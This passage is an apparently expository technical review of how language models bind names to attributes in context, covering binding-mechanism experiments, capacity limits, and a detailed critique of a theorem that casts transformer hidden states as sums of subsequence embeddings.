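The reflexive mechanism needs a further check, because the copied state might already have contained the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the answer in the second prompt with "cod", which didn't occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. So at the earlier layer the state held a pointer with no target in the prompt it was copied into, and it held the answer itself only at the later layer.

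In tests of nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups in lists of 20 groups but accounted for only about 20% of responses in the middle. Many of the other responses there named an attribute from a nearby group, as if the model had the group's position slightly wrong. The positional mechanism became steadily weaker in the middle as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the longest left this pattern largely unchanged, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

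Lexical and reflexive retrieval made up much of the difference. Which mattered more depended on the word order. In groups of three words, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument, the model relied mainly on reflexive retrieval when the question asked for the first word and on lexical retrieval when it asked for the last.

### How well the combination predicts answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula for the logit of the answer from group $i$, given the groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select:

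$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on group $i_P$, and the curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the group's place in the list. The other two terms each raise the probability of a single answer. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 numbers to fit. The table shows the similarity between its predicted probabilities and Gemma-2-2b's on held-out combinations, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

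| Mechanisms included | First word asked for | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Positional and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Lexical and reflexive | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The fit is close, and the fall in the second and third rows matches what word order allows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 runs for each combination of groups before comparing them with the formula. This removes the variation between particular words, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also takes the three selected groups as given, so it describes how the model weighs the mechanisms but doesn't explain how it computes each one.

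### Failures with many pairs

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters could recall. Their threshold is the smallest number of pairs at which recall falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with one pair. The threshold ranged from 3 to 24, the largest number they tested, among the 29 models that could recall a single pair. It stayed between 3 and 6 for Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion.

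Size alone therefore doesn't determine the limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a median limit of 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with newer ones, but among models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, they could no longer detect a difference after controlling for size. That comparison included only three newer models. All 30 models in the study are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems.

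When a model answers wrongly, it may never have formed the link, or it may have formed it and not used it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs followed by 64 random tokens and a question. They trained a linear classifier to read the right answer from the hidden state at the last token. On questions that the models got wrong, the classifier was right about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, while random guessing among the eight would be right 12.5% of the time. When they changed only the name in the question, the classifier's answer tended to change with it, so it wasn't just picking up the most recent word.

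They also pushed the hidden state towards the classifier's answer whenever it differed from the model's. In a version with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, so some errors occur even though the hidden state contains the right information. But the change also turned some right answers into wrong ones, and in a separate implementation it fixed at most 19% of the errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. The classifier was also wrong on about two thirds of the questions that the models got wrong, where the link may be missing or hard to read.

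### Shared marks or a vector for each pair

With a subsequence embedding, the model would represent the same prompt by adding a vector for the pair (Dax, baker) instead of adding a mark to "baker". This vector would be nearly orthogonal to the vectors for (Wug, baker) and (Dax, pilot). For 1,000 names and 1,000 jobs, the model would need a million pair vectors. With marks, it needs 2,000 word vectors plus two vectors for each place in the list, and the same vectors work for new combinations.

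The swap experiment is evidence for marks, at least for short lists. If each country's hidden state contained a vector for its own pair and no mark, averaging over 500 prompts with different pairs would leave each of those vectors at about 1/500 of its strength. Adding the average to a new prompt could not break the link between Alice and France or create one between Alice and Thailand. Yet it reversed nearly every answer. A component that the pair vectors share and that depends on the pair's place in the list could explain this result, but such a component would be a mark.

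Models' difficulty with sentences that link one word to two people in different ways also seems to be evidence against pair vectors. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. The hidden state at "food" has to link Alice with preparing and Bob with consuming. If it contains only the word and the two people's marks, it doesn't show who does which. Vectors for whole subsequences would make the task easy, because "Bob prepares drinks" is a subsequence of the text and "Bob prepares food" is not. Most of the models they tested, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, had trouble with the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, but their answers don't show whether they use such vectors or another method.

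A model can fail this task even when it has the relevant information. In Qwen3-32B, Bogdan and Lindsey could read the traits of both the current character and the previous one from a single token's activations, where the two characters' traits were represented in largely unrelated directions. The model used the information about the previous character to work out who came next in a list, but not to answer which character had a given trait.

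A multiple-choice task in which the options appeared before the question provides evidence against the shared-mark account. Feng and Steinhardt used one prompt with the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" and another with the letters exchanged. They copied only the hidden states at the end of each option, such as those for "ative" and the following whitespace, from one prompt to the other. Those tokens and their order were the same in both prompts, so under the shared-mark account the model's answers should not have changed. But the model, Tulu-13b, switched its answers almost completely. The copied states must therefore have contained the letter as well as the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

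Direct binding still doesn't require a pair vector, because the state could be the vector for "Negative" plus a separate trace of "C", like the one a previous-token head writes. The lexical mechanism is ambiguous in the same way. It needs something at "baker" that matches "Dax", which could be either a trace or a pair vector.

A substitution could separate the two. Let $h(\text{Dax}, \text{baker})$ be the hidden state at the job when the sentence is "Dax is a baker", with the preceding text fixed, and compute

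$$\hat h = h(\text{Wug}, \text{baker}) + h(\text{Dax}, \text{pilot}) - h(\text{Wug}, \text{pilot})$$

If each state is the sum of a word, a mark and a trace of the name, the terms for "Wug" and "pilot" cancel and $\hat h$ equals $h(\text{Dax}, \text{baker})$. Replacing $h(\text{Dax}, \text{baker})$ with $\hat h$ should then leave the answer unchanged. If the link depends on a pair vector, $\hat h$ contains the vectors for three wrong pairs and almost nothing of the right one, so the same replacement should make the model lose the link between Dax and baking.

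The sentence should be in the middle of a long list, where the positional mechanism is weak. Near either end, that mechanism alone could produce "baker" and hide the loss of a pair vector. A wrong answer could also mean that adding and subtracting states had damaged the representation of the job. To rule this out, one would check that the model can still output the job mentioned in the sentence when the question doesn't depend on the name.

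## The claim that a hidden state is a weighted sum of subsequence embeddings

A vector for the pair (Dax, baker) is an embedding of a two-token subsequence. Sun and colleagues have a theorem about longer subsequences, which describes a transformer whose hidden state at each position is a sum of vectors, one for each subsequence that ends there and belongs to a chosen set. Their proof sets the transformer's weights by hand, so it shows that a transformer can represent such a sum but not that training produces one.

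### What the theorem states

Fix in advance a set $\mathcal S$ that contains every single token and $N_s$ longer subsequences of up to $\eta$ tokens. Give each member $u$ a unit vector $\varphi(u)$. According to the theorem, there are weights for which every input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ produces hidden states of the form

$$h_t = \sum_{u \,\in\, \mathcal S(t)} \mu_u\, \varphi(u), \qquad \mu_u > 0, \qquad |\varphi(u)\cdot\varphi(u')| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for } u \neq u'$$

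Here $\mathcal S(t)$ contains the members of $\mathcal S$ that are subsequences of the first $t$ tokens and end in the token $x_t$. The coefficient $\mu_u$ is the strength of $u$ in the hidden state.

Suppose the members of $\mathcal S$ with more than one token are [Dax, is], [a, baker] and [Dax, is, a, baker]. At the last token of "Dax is a baker", the hidden state is a sum of three vectors, for [baker], [a, baker] and [Dax, is, a, baker]. At "is", it is a sum of the vectors for [is] and [Dax, is]. The pair [is, baker] is a subsequence of the prompt, but it isn't in $\mathcal S$, so it has no vector.

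In the theorem, subsequences missing from the prompt have zero weight in the sum, and those present have positive weight. Without these conditions on the weights, the claim would be trivial. If $\mathcal S$ has more members than the hidden state has dimensions and their vectors span the space, every hidden state of every model is a weighted sum of those vectors, in infinitely many ways.

Sun and colleagues state three costs. (The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.)

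| Resource | Stated cost |
|---|---|
| Number of layers | $O(\log_2 \eta)$ |
| Neurons in each feed-forward layer | $O(N_s\,\eta)$ |
| Dimension $d$ of the hidden state | $O\big(\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(\varepsilon(\lvert V\rvert + N_s\eta))\big)$ |

The depth is logarithmic because each layer doubles the length of the subsequences that the model can detect.

### Building "Dax is a baker" in two layers

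The construction splits every chosen subsequence into a left part and a right part of about equal length, then keeps splitting the parts until only single tokens remain. The transformer puts them back together from the bottom up. In the example, the first layer builds [Dax, is] and [a, baker], and the second layer joins them into [Dax, is, a, baker].

Each layer has two attention heads. The matching head attends from the end of a right part to the end of the left part that belongs with it. To join $u = [l, r]$ for all the $u$ that a layer has to build, its query-key circuit is

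$$W = \gamma \sum_{u=[l,r]} \varphi(l)\,\varphi(r)^\top$$

with a large number $\gamma$. The score of position $j$ is $h_j^\top W h_t$. If only one chosen subsequence is involved, this is $\gamma$ times the strength of $l$ at $j$ times the strength of $r$ at the current position $t$. The copying head is supposed to attend only to the current position and pass on its hidden state unchanged.

Call the outputs of the two heads $m_t$ and $c_t$. The feed-forward layer has one neuron for each $u$, with output

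$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\varphi(l)\cdot m_t + \varphi(r)\cdot c_t - 1\big)$$

If both parts have strength 1, the neuron outputs 1. If only one is present, the sum in the bracket is at most 0 and the neuron outputs 0. The output weights multiply this value by $\varphi(u)$, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state.

Take $\gamma = 5$, treat the vectors as exactly orthogonal, and suppose for now that the copying head works perfectly. The first layer then gives these results:

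| Current token | Attention of the matching head | [Dax, is] neuron | [a, baker] neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dax | Dax 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| is | Dax 0.993, is 0.007 | 0.993 | 0 |
| a | 0.333 on each of Dax, is, a | 0 | 0 |
| baker | a 0.980, 0.007 on each other token | 0 | 0.980 |

At "a", every score is zero because no chosen pair ends in "a", so the head spreads its attention evenly. The threshold of 1 then keeps both neurons inactive. After this layer, the hidden state at "is" is $\varphi(\text{is}) + 0.993\,\varphi([\text{Dax, is}])$, and the hidden state at "baker" is $\varphi(\text{baker}) + 0.980\,\varphi([\text{a, baker}])$.

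In the second layer, the matching head at "baker" gives "is" a score of $5 \times 0.993 \times 0.980 = 4.87$ and everything else a score of 0. It puts 0.977 of its attention on "is", so its output contains [Dax, is] with strength 0.971. The neuron for the whole phrase outputs $0.971 + 0.980 - 1 = 0.951$. The hidden state at "baker" is now

$$\varphi(\text{baker}) + 0.980\,\varphi([\text{a, baker}]) + 0.951\,\varphi([\text{Dax, is, a, baker}])$$

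as the theorem requires. A third layer could join two subsequences of four tokens into one of eight. Odd lengths work too, with [Dax, is, baker] splitting into [Dax, is] and [baker].

These steps don't require the tokens to be adjacent. In "Dax, they tell me, is by all accounts a truly gifted baker", the same heads and neurons would find the same parts, though $\gamma$ would need to be larger because there are more tokens to attend to. With 999 irrelevant positions, the right position gets only 13% of the attention when $\gamma = 5$, but more than 99.9% when $\gamma = 15$. So $\gamma$ must be well above the logarithm of the prompt length.

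### How much room the construction needs

Building a subsequence of $\eta$ tokens from single tokens takes $\eta - 1$ joins, however one splits it, and each join needs a neuron. Subsequences can share parts, but if most of their parts differ, the number of neurons still grows in proportion to the number of subsequences. Feed-forward layers are commonly about four times as wide as the hidden state, which means 16,384 neurons per layer for $d = 4{,}096$. A model with 32 such layers has 524,288 neurons. A single 20-token prompt has exactly that many subsequences ending at its last token, and the same neurons would have to handle every prompt the model might receive. Schemes that use fewer neurons may exist, in which several neurons together detect many subsequences, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

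The dimension looks like a much smaller requirement, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. Sun and colleagues derive this growth from an upper limit on how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit into a space, but the construction needs a lower limit, which guarantees that enough of them exist. The earlier result for random vectors provides one, since $d \ge 4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for $N$ vectors. A million subsequences of up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 need at most about 16 million vectors. For these, about 1,700 dimensions are enough with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and about 6,600 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

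The dimension $d$ must also be large enough to limit interference in the query-key circuit $W$. This circuit adds up one term for each join in the layer, and because the vectors are only nearly orthogonal, every term contributes a little to every score. If $M$ is the number of joins and the vectors are random, this interference is typically about $\sqrt M/d$ times as large as the score of a correct match. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a million joins, the ratio is 0.24, which is tolerable. With 17 million joins it is 1, and the matching head can no longer distinguish a chosen pair from an arbitrary one. A better choice of vectors might help for a particular set $\mathcal S$, but $W$ has only $d^2$ entries, so it can't store an arbitrary choice of many more than $d^2$ pairs unless each entry is extremely precise. The theorem's logarithmic bound is therefore too optimistic for large sets, where $d$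 has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of joins per layer.

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural et al., 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns its weights and has random, non-orthogonal token embeddings. The model has to find the one informative token in a sequence and output that token's label. Earlier theory mostly assumed orthogonal embeddings or unlimited data. Without those assumptions, storage capacity depends multiplicatively on the number of training samples, the embedding dimension and the sequence length, and a lower bound shows that this dependence is inherent in the problem. The task is much simpler than detecting subsequences, but the result also suggests that one can't judge capacity just by counting how many vectors fit.

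### When the parts are in the wrong order

Working through small inputs by hand reveals several gaps in the proof in the April 2025 preprint. The most serious gap concerns word order, which is part of the definition of a subsequence. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the published proof may differ.

If the input is "a Dax is baker", a scrambled version of the example, the first layer detects [Dax, is] at "is" and [a, baker] at "baker", since "a" comes before "baker". In the second layer, the matching head at "baker" finds [Dax, is] at an earlier position, so the neuron for [Dax, is, a, baker] fires, even though this is not a subsequence of the input because "a" comes before "Dax". An ordinary sentence can cause the same error. "Ask a friend whether Dax is our baker" contains the four words in the scrambled order, so the hidden state at "baker" would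 contain the vector for "Dax is a baker".

This happens because the vector for [a, baker] records where the pair ends but not where it starts. Two parts form a valid subsequence only if the left part ends before the right part starts, so checking this requires the position of "a". Larger weights can't help, since they only sharpen the attention to "is". Adding each token's position doesn't help by itself either, because it provides only the positions of "is" and "baker".

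One fix is to store each part with its starting position. For example, the model could have a separate vector for [a, baker] for each position where "a" could appear. If a part occurs several times, only the latest start matters. This might keep the depth logarithmic, but for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model would need up to about 1,000 versions of each part, and correspondingly more vectors and neurons.

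A simpler repair is to split off one token at a time. The right part is then always the current token, which starts and ends at the same position, so any left part that ends earlier is in the right order. The model builds [Dax, is], then [Dax, is, a], then [Dax, is, a, baker]. In the scrambled input it never builds [Dax, is, a], because no "a" follows "is". The total number of joins per subsequence is still $\eta - 1$, so this takes no more neurons overall. But the depth grows from about $\log_2 \eta$ layers to $\eta - 1$:

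| Longest subsequence | Layers when halving | Layers when splitting off one token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 2 | 3 |
| 6 tokens | 3 | 5 |
| 16 tokens | 4 | 15 |
| 64 tokens | 6 | 63 |

The subsequence "Dax baker Dax works as a", which answers the opening prompt, has six tokens and would require five layers, fewer than a modern model has. A link that runs through 100 tokens would require more than the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, but only seven layers under the original theorem.

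Repeated tokens cause a related error. Suppose $\mathcal S$ contains [very, very]. Causal attention includes the current position, so at a single "very" the matching head finds the left part "very" at that same position, and the neuron fires although the word has occurred only once. Splitting off one token per layer doesn't prevent this. Position information is enough to prevent this error, because the head only has to give the current position a low score.

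### Copying the current state

The worked example assumed a perfect copying head. In the proof, both the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit of this head are the identity matrix, so the score of each position is the dot product of its hidden state with the current token's hidden state. In the first layer, the current token gets a score of 1 and every different token gets a score of about 0. The current token therefore gets $e/(e+4) = 0.40$ of the attention among five distinct tokens and 0.003 among 1,000, but the proof requires a value close to 1.

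This is enough to break the four-token example. Let $\gamma$ be as large as one likes, so that the matching head is perfect. The copying head puts 0.73 of its attention on the current token at "is" and 0.48 at "baker", so these are the strengths of [Dax, is] and [a, baker] after the first layer. In the second layer, the copying head at "baker" dilutes [a, baker] again, to 0.25. The neuron for the whole phrase receives $0.73 + 0.25 - 1 = -0.02$ and stays silent. (Sun and colleagues specify a threshold of 1 for the first layer and only a suitable one for later layers. A slightly lower threshold would rescue this prompt, but not longer ones, where the dilution is worse.)

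Multiplying the identity matrix by a large number fixes the problem in the first layer. With a factor of 10 and five distinct tokens, the current token gets more than 99.9% of the attention. If the same token occurs earlier, the copies share the attention, but this does no harm because their hidden states are identical in the first layer.

In later layers, a hidden state can have a larger dot product with an earlier hidden state than with itself. Suppose [Dax, baker] and [Wug, baker] are in $\mathcal S$ and the input is "Dax Dax baker Wug baker". After the first layer, the first "baker" contains [Dax, baker] with strength 1, and the second contains [Dax, baker] with strength 2/3 and [Wug, baker] with strength 1/3. The hidden state at the second "baker" then has a dot product of 1.56 with itself and 1.67 with the hidden state at the first "baker". If the head multiplied these dot products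 by 100, it would copy almost entirely from the earlier position and lose [Wug, baker].

Position information solves this problem, but a standard transformer doesn't need the copying head, because its feed-forward layer can read the current state exactly from the residual stream. Sun and colleagues use a different layout, in which the feed-forward layer reads only the concatenated outputs of the heads. For the construction to work in a standard transformer, the matching head has to write the left parts in separate directions, so that "Dax as an earlier token" and "Dax as the current token" don't get mixed up. The left parts also stay in the residual stream unless the feed-forward layer subtracts them, which takes about two more neurons per coordinate. Without the subtraction, the hidden state at "baker" would contain vectors for other words as well as for subsequences ending in "baker", so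 the formula in the theorem would not describe it exactly.

The construction also uses heads as wide as the hidden state. A head with $d_{\text{head}} = 128$ can pass on only a 128-dimensional projection of its input, so a real layer would need many heads to do what the single matching head does in the construction.

### One threshold for strong and weak parts

The neurons work as intended when each part is either missing or has a strength close to 1, but the strengths vary because attention is shared. If three chosen pairs end in "baker" and their first words are all in the prompt, each pair has a strength of about 1/3. Suppose [a, baker] is one of them, and the matching head divides its attention equally between [Dax, is] and another left part. The neuron for [Dax, is, a, baker] then receives $1/2 + 1/3 - 1$, which is negative, so it doesn't activate even though both parts are present and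 in order. Increasing $\gamma$ doesn't help, because equal scores still receive equal attention.

Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let the neuron fire here. But in another prompt, [a, baker] might have a strength of 0.98 without "Dax is", and the neuron would fire on that alone. If the strengths of present parts range from $a$ to $b$, a single threshold $\theta$ works only when $b \le \theta < 2a$, so the strongest part must be less than twice as strong as the weakest.

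Larger weights in the feed-forward layer repair this, together with a second neuron for each join. Let $p$ be the strength of the left part and $q$ that of the right part, and replace the neuron's output with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(K(p+q-1)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(K(p+q-1) - 1\big)$$

The difference never exceeds 1. If $q = 1$, it equals 1 for every $p$ of at least $1/K$, and it is 0 if either part is missing. Every subsequence that the layer detects then enters the next layer with strength 1 and can serve there as an exact right part. When each layer splits off one token, $q$ is the strength of the current token, so $q = 1$ from the start. The cap still matters in that case, because without it the strength of a subsequence is a product of attention shares. With shares of 1/3 in each of five layers, a six-token subsequence would have a strength of 0.004. However, a large $K$ also multiplies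 the interference from other vectors.

Larger weights also worsen another problem. A position's score adds up over all the chosen left parts found there, so positions with fewer matches get less attention. Suppose $\mathcal S$ contains [Dax, is, baker], [Dax, a, baker] and [is, a, baker], and all strengths are capped at 1. At "baker" in "Dax is a baker", the position of "a" has two matching left parts, [Dax, a] and [is, a], and gets a score of $2\gamma$. The position of "is" has one, [Dax, is], and gets $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 5$, "is" receives less than 1% of the attention. With $\gamma = 20$, its share is about two billionths, so the coefficient of [Dax, is, baker] is positive in theory but negligible in practice. Without the cap, differences in strength between positions have a similar effect.

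More heads would reduce this competition, and a separate head for each chosen subsequence would remove it. Each of these heads would need to pass on only a single number. But the theorem's stated requirements assume two heads per layer, and Mistral-7B has only 1,024 heads across all its layers.

The last error is in the formula for $\mu$, and it doesn't affect whether the construction works. When a token occurs $C$ times before the current position, the formula gives it a weight of $\exp(C\gamma)$ in the softmax. Each copy has its own position and a score of $\gamma$, so the correct weight is $C\exp(\gamma)$. Suppose "Dax" occurs twice and "Wug" once before "baker", and both pairs are in $\mathcal S$. With $\gamma = 5$, the printed formula gives them shares of 0.993 and 0.007, while the head gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The correct coefficients are proportional to counts, like an induction head's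 estimates.

### What a repaired version would establish

The construction seems to work for prompts up to a fixed length if it splits off one token per layer and has position information, exact access to the current state, capped neurons and extra heads. A transformer can therefore have hidden states of the claimed form for a set of subsequences that its designer chooses. However, this repaired version is much deeper and larger than the stated requirements suggest.

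A different restriction, banning recursion in the grammar, allows a small depth without the error in word order. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, build a transformer that predicts possible next words in artificial languages. A grammar generates each sentence by expanding a start symbol into smaller phrases, level by level, down to single words. Without recursion, the number of levels is fixed. The transformer reverses this process by combining words into phrases and phrases into larger ones, with a vector for each type of phrase.

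The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels. If every phrase has two parts, a sentence with $k$ levels has $2^k$ words, so the number of layers is again logarithmic in sentence length. This works because phrases are contiguous and the attention weights depend only on position. The shape of a sentence's tree determines where each phrase begins and ends, so two phrases can't overlap by mistake. The number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of grammar rules, whereas simply memorising all the sentences would take exponentially many. Nandakumar and colleagues also give the symbols orthogonal directions, so the symbols don't interfere with each other. Their result supports the general idea of building larger units layer by layer, but it doesn't cover subsequences with arbitrary gaps.

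Both results are existence proofs. The theorem establishes that some setting of the weights makes a transformer work as a subsequence embedding model, but not that gradient descent finds that setting rather than a quite different one that predicts equally well. Sun and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem when they write in the NeurIPS abstract that transformers "effectively function as subsequence embedding models". The designer also chooses the set $\mathcal S$, and the theorem holds whether it contains "Dax baker Dax works as a", "Dax pilot Dax works as a", or neither. So we can't use the theorem to determine which subsequences a trained model uses, or why the model gives a wrong answer.

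The theorem also has limited bearing on associations that are new in the prompt. The construction needs a term in the matching head and at least one neuron for every chosen subsequence, and all of these are in the weights before the model reads the prompt. Training would not have created an entry for "Dax baker Dax works as a", because Dax is an invented name. Unlike induction heads and the shared marks found in binding experiments, fixed patterns don't carry over to new names. If trained models do represent subsequences as the theorem describes, those subsequences are probably combinations that were common in the training text, and something else has to connect Dax with baking.

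## What the weights in the sum represent

In Sun and colleagues' theorem, the coefficient $\mu$ is the strength of a subsequence in a hidden state. A subsequence can be strongly present there and still have no effect on the next token. Sun and colleagues use three more quantities to get from hidden states to predictions. The scaling value $\omega$ and the learned association $\hat\Psi$ come from the model's last layer, while the subsequence association $\Psi$ is a statistic over many inputs.

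### From hidden states to a logit

Sun and colleagues assume that the last layer consists of a single attention head and that the model reads the logits directly from its output. If the final position gives position $t$ an attention weight $a_t$, the logit of token $y$ is

$$f(y) = \sum_t a_t\; \varphi(y)^\top W_{OV}\, h_t$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the output-value circuit. Now replace each $h_t$ with its sum of subsequence embeddings, writing $\mu_u(t)$ for the coefficient of $u$ at position $t$, and collect the terms for each $u$:

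$$f(y) = \sum_u \hat\Psi(y,u)\;\omega(u), \qquad \hat\Psi(y,u) = \varphi(y)^\top W_{OV}\,\varphi(u), \qquad \omega(u) = \sum_t a_t\,\mu_u(t)$$

Sun and colleagues call $\omega$ only "a scaling value", but the substitution shows that it is the strength of $u$ at each position, weighted by the attention that position receives. (Their appendix groups the factors differently and leaves $\mu$ out of the scaling value, so the symbols there don't match one for one.) The score $\hat\Psi(y,u)$ depends only on the weights and the embeddings, so it is the same in every prompt.

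In this example with invented numbers, the prompt is "keep that in" and the chosen set contains the single tokens and the pair [keep, in]. "Keep" and "that" each have an output score of 0 for both candidate words.

| Subsequence | $\mu$ | Attention where it ends | $\omega$ | $\hat\Psi$ for "mind" | $\hat\Psi$ for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [keep] | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| [that] | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
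| [in] | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 4 |
| [keep, in] | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 5 | 0 |

The pair adds $5 \times 0.54 = 2.70$ to the logit of "mind", and [in] adds 0.60, for a total of 3.30. The logit of "the" is $4 \times 0.60 = 2.40$, so "mind" is $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$ times as likely as "the". If half of the last layer's attention moves to earlier text that supports neither word, every $\omega$ in the table halves, and "mind" is only 1.6 times as likely, even though $\mu$ for the pair is still 0.9. If the attention stays the same but $\mu$ for the pair drops to 0.45, the logit of "mind" falls to 1.95 while that of "the" stays at 2.40, so "the" becomes more likely.

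Whether a subsequence makes a token more likely depends on how its $\hat\Psi$ for that token compares with its $\hat\Psi$ for other tokens, not on whether the value is positive. If [that] added 10 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, the probabilities would stay the same.

This formula, with one term per subsequence, also depends on the simplified last layer. A residual connection would only add another linear term to the sum. But a feed-forward layer after the attention applies a nonlinear function to the whole mixture, so the logit no longer splits exactly into separate contributions.

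### An association measured over many inputs

The subsequence association compares how often an output occurs with and without a condition on the input:

$$\Psi(y,u) = \log \frac{P(y \text{ in the output} \mid u \text{ in the input})}{P(y \text{ in the output})}$$

The inputs come from a distribution of real-world text, and the outputs come from the model. Sun and colleagues define $\Psi$ for whole output subsequences, the simplest of which is a single token. $\Psi$ extends pointwise mutual information, which Church and Hanks introduced in 1990 to measure associations between words.

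Unlike $\hat\Psi$, this quantity can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose a token $a$ always raises the log probability of $y$ by 1. If $a$ is rare, $\Psi(y,a)$ is close to 1. If half of all inputs contain $a$, the overall probability of $y$ already includes some of its effect, and $\Psi(y,a)$ is $1 - \log\frac{1+e}{2} \approx 0.38$. If every input contains $a$, $\Psi(y,a)$ is zero.

$\Psi$ is also a correlation. If "please" tends to occur in the same prompts as "keep … in", it will have a positive association with "mind" even in a model whose predictions don't depend on "please". $\Psi$ can't exceed $-\log P(y)$, because a probability can't exceed 1, but $\hat\Psi$ has no such limit.

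Sun and colleagues acknowledge that $\hat\Psi$ and $\Psi$ differ in form but describe both as capturing the meaning of subsequence associations. That is fair as a loose description. In the worked example, $\hat\Psi$ for [keep, in] is 5 whatever text the model reads, while $\Psi$ depends on which inputs one counts and could be almost anything from zero to its upper bound.

### Why the associations do not add up

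A proposition in the April 2025 preprint states that, under an independence assumption, the associations of all subsequences of a prompt $s$ add up to the log probability of the output:

$$\log P(y \mid s) = \log P(y) + \sum_{u \sqsubseteq s} \Psi(y,u)$$

where $u \sqsubseteq s$ means that $u$ is a subsequence of $s$. The proof assumes that the subsequences occur independently of each other, both in general and among the inputs that lead to $y$. Bayes' rule then turns the probability into a product with one factor per subsequence, and taking logarithms gives the sum. Naive Bayes classifiers rest on a similar calculation, usually with single words as the items.

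Subsequences can't meet this assumption because longer ones contain shorter ones. Whenever [keep, in] is in an input, so is [keep]. If the two were independent, the probability of finding both would be $P([\text{keep}]) \times P([\text{keep, in}])$, but it is $P([\text{keep, in}])$. These are equal only if every input contains "keep" or no input contains the pair.

Suppose $y$ has a probability of 0.1%, and two rare, unrelated tokens $a$ and $b$ each add 1 to its log-odds, with no further effect when they occur together. For such an unlikely output, log-odds and log probabilities are nearly the same, so the associations are about 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 2 for the pair. These sum to 4, but the true effect of having both tokens is 2. The proposition therefore gives $y$ a probability of about 5.5%, when the correct value is about 0.7%.

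The error grows quickly with length. In a prompt of 20 different tokens, each token belongs to $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ subsequences. If only one token matters and it raises the log probability by 1, every subsequence that contains it has an association of about 1, and the formula gives a probability far above 1. A simpler problem is that the full prompt is one of its own subsequences. If all inputs have the same length, its association equals $\log P(y \mid s) - \log P(y)$, so the associations of all the shorter subsequences would have to sum to zero for the formula to hold.

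Sun and colleagues write that near-orthogonal embeddings make the associations act independently, consistent with the proposition, but orthogonal embeddings do not make subsequences occur independently in text. The embeddings of [keep] and [keep, in] can be exactly orthogonal, which lets the model give each its own output score without interference, yet "keep" is still present whenever the pair is. This does not affect the formula for the logit, which follows from algebra and requires no assumption about how often subsequences occur.

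In practice, Sun and colleagues compare the strongest association for a wrong answer with the strongest for the right one, rather than computing the full sum. They argue that one subsequence often dominates. This comparison avoids counting the same token many times, but it favours long subsequences. If a prompt always produces $y$, the whole prompt's association with $y$ reaches the maximum of $-\log P(y)$, and no shorter subsequence can exceed it. Their search algorithm reports the best subsequence of each length, so it at least compares subsequences of equal length.

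### Subset interactions

To get a sum that is exact, each set of tokens should count only for what it adds beyond its smaller subsets. Let $v(B)$ be an output of the model, such as the log-odds of $y$, when only the tokens in $B$ are present and the others have been removed. The subset interaction of a set $A$ is

$$I(A) = \sum_{B\subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\; v(B)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of tokens in $A$. For one token this is $v(a) - v(\varnothing)$, the change from an input with everything removed. For two tokens it is

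$$I(\{a,b\}) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

Mathematicians call this calculation Möbius inversion. In game theory, $I(A)$ is the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, and measures what a coalition of players earns beyond the earnings of its smaller coalitions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to neural networks and restate the result that makes it useful here:

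$$v(A) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq B\subseteq A} I(B)$$

This holds for the full prompt and for every way of removing tokens from it. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the interactions are 1, 1 and 0, and they sum to 2, as they should.

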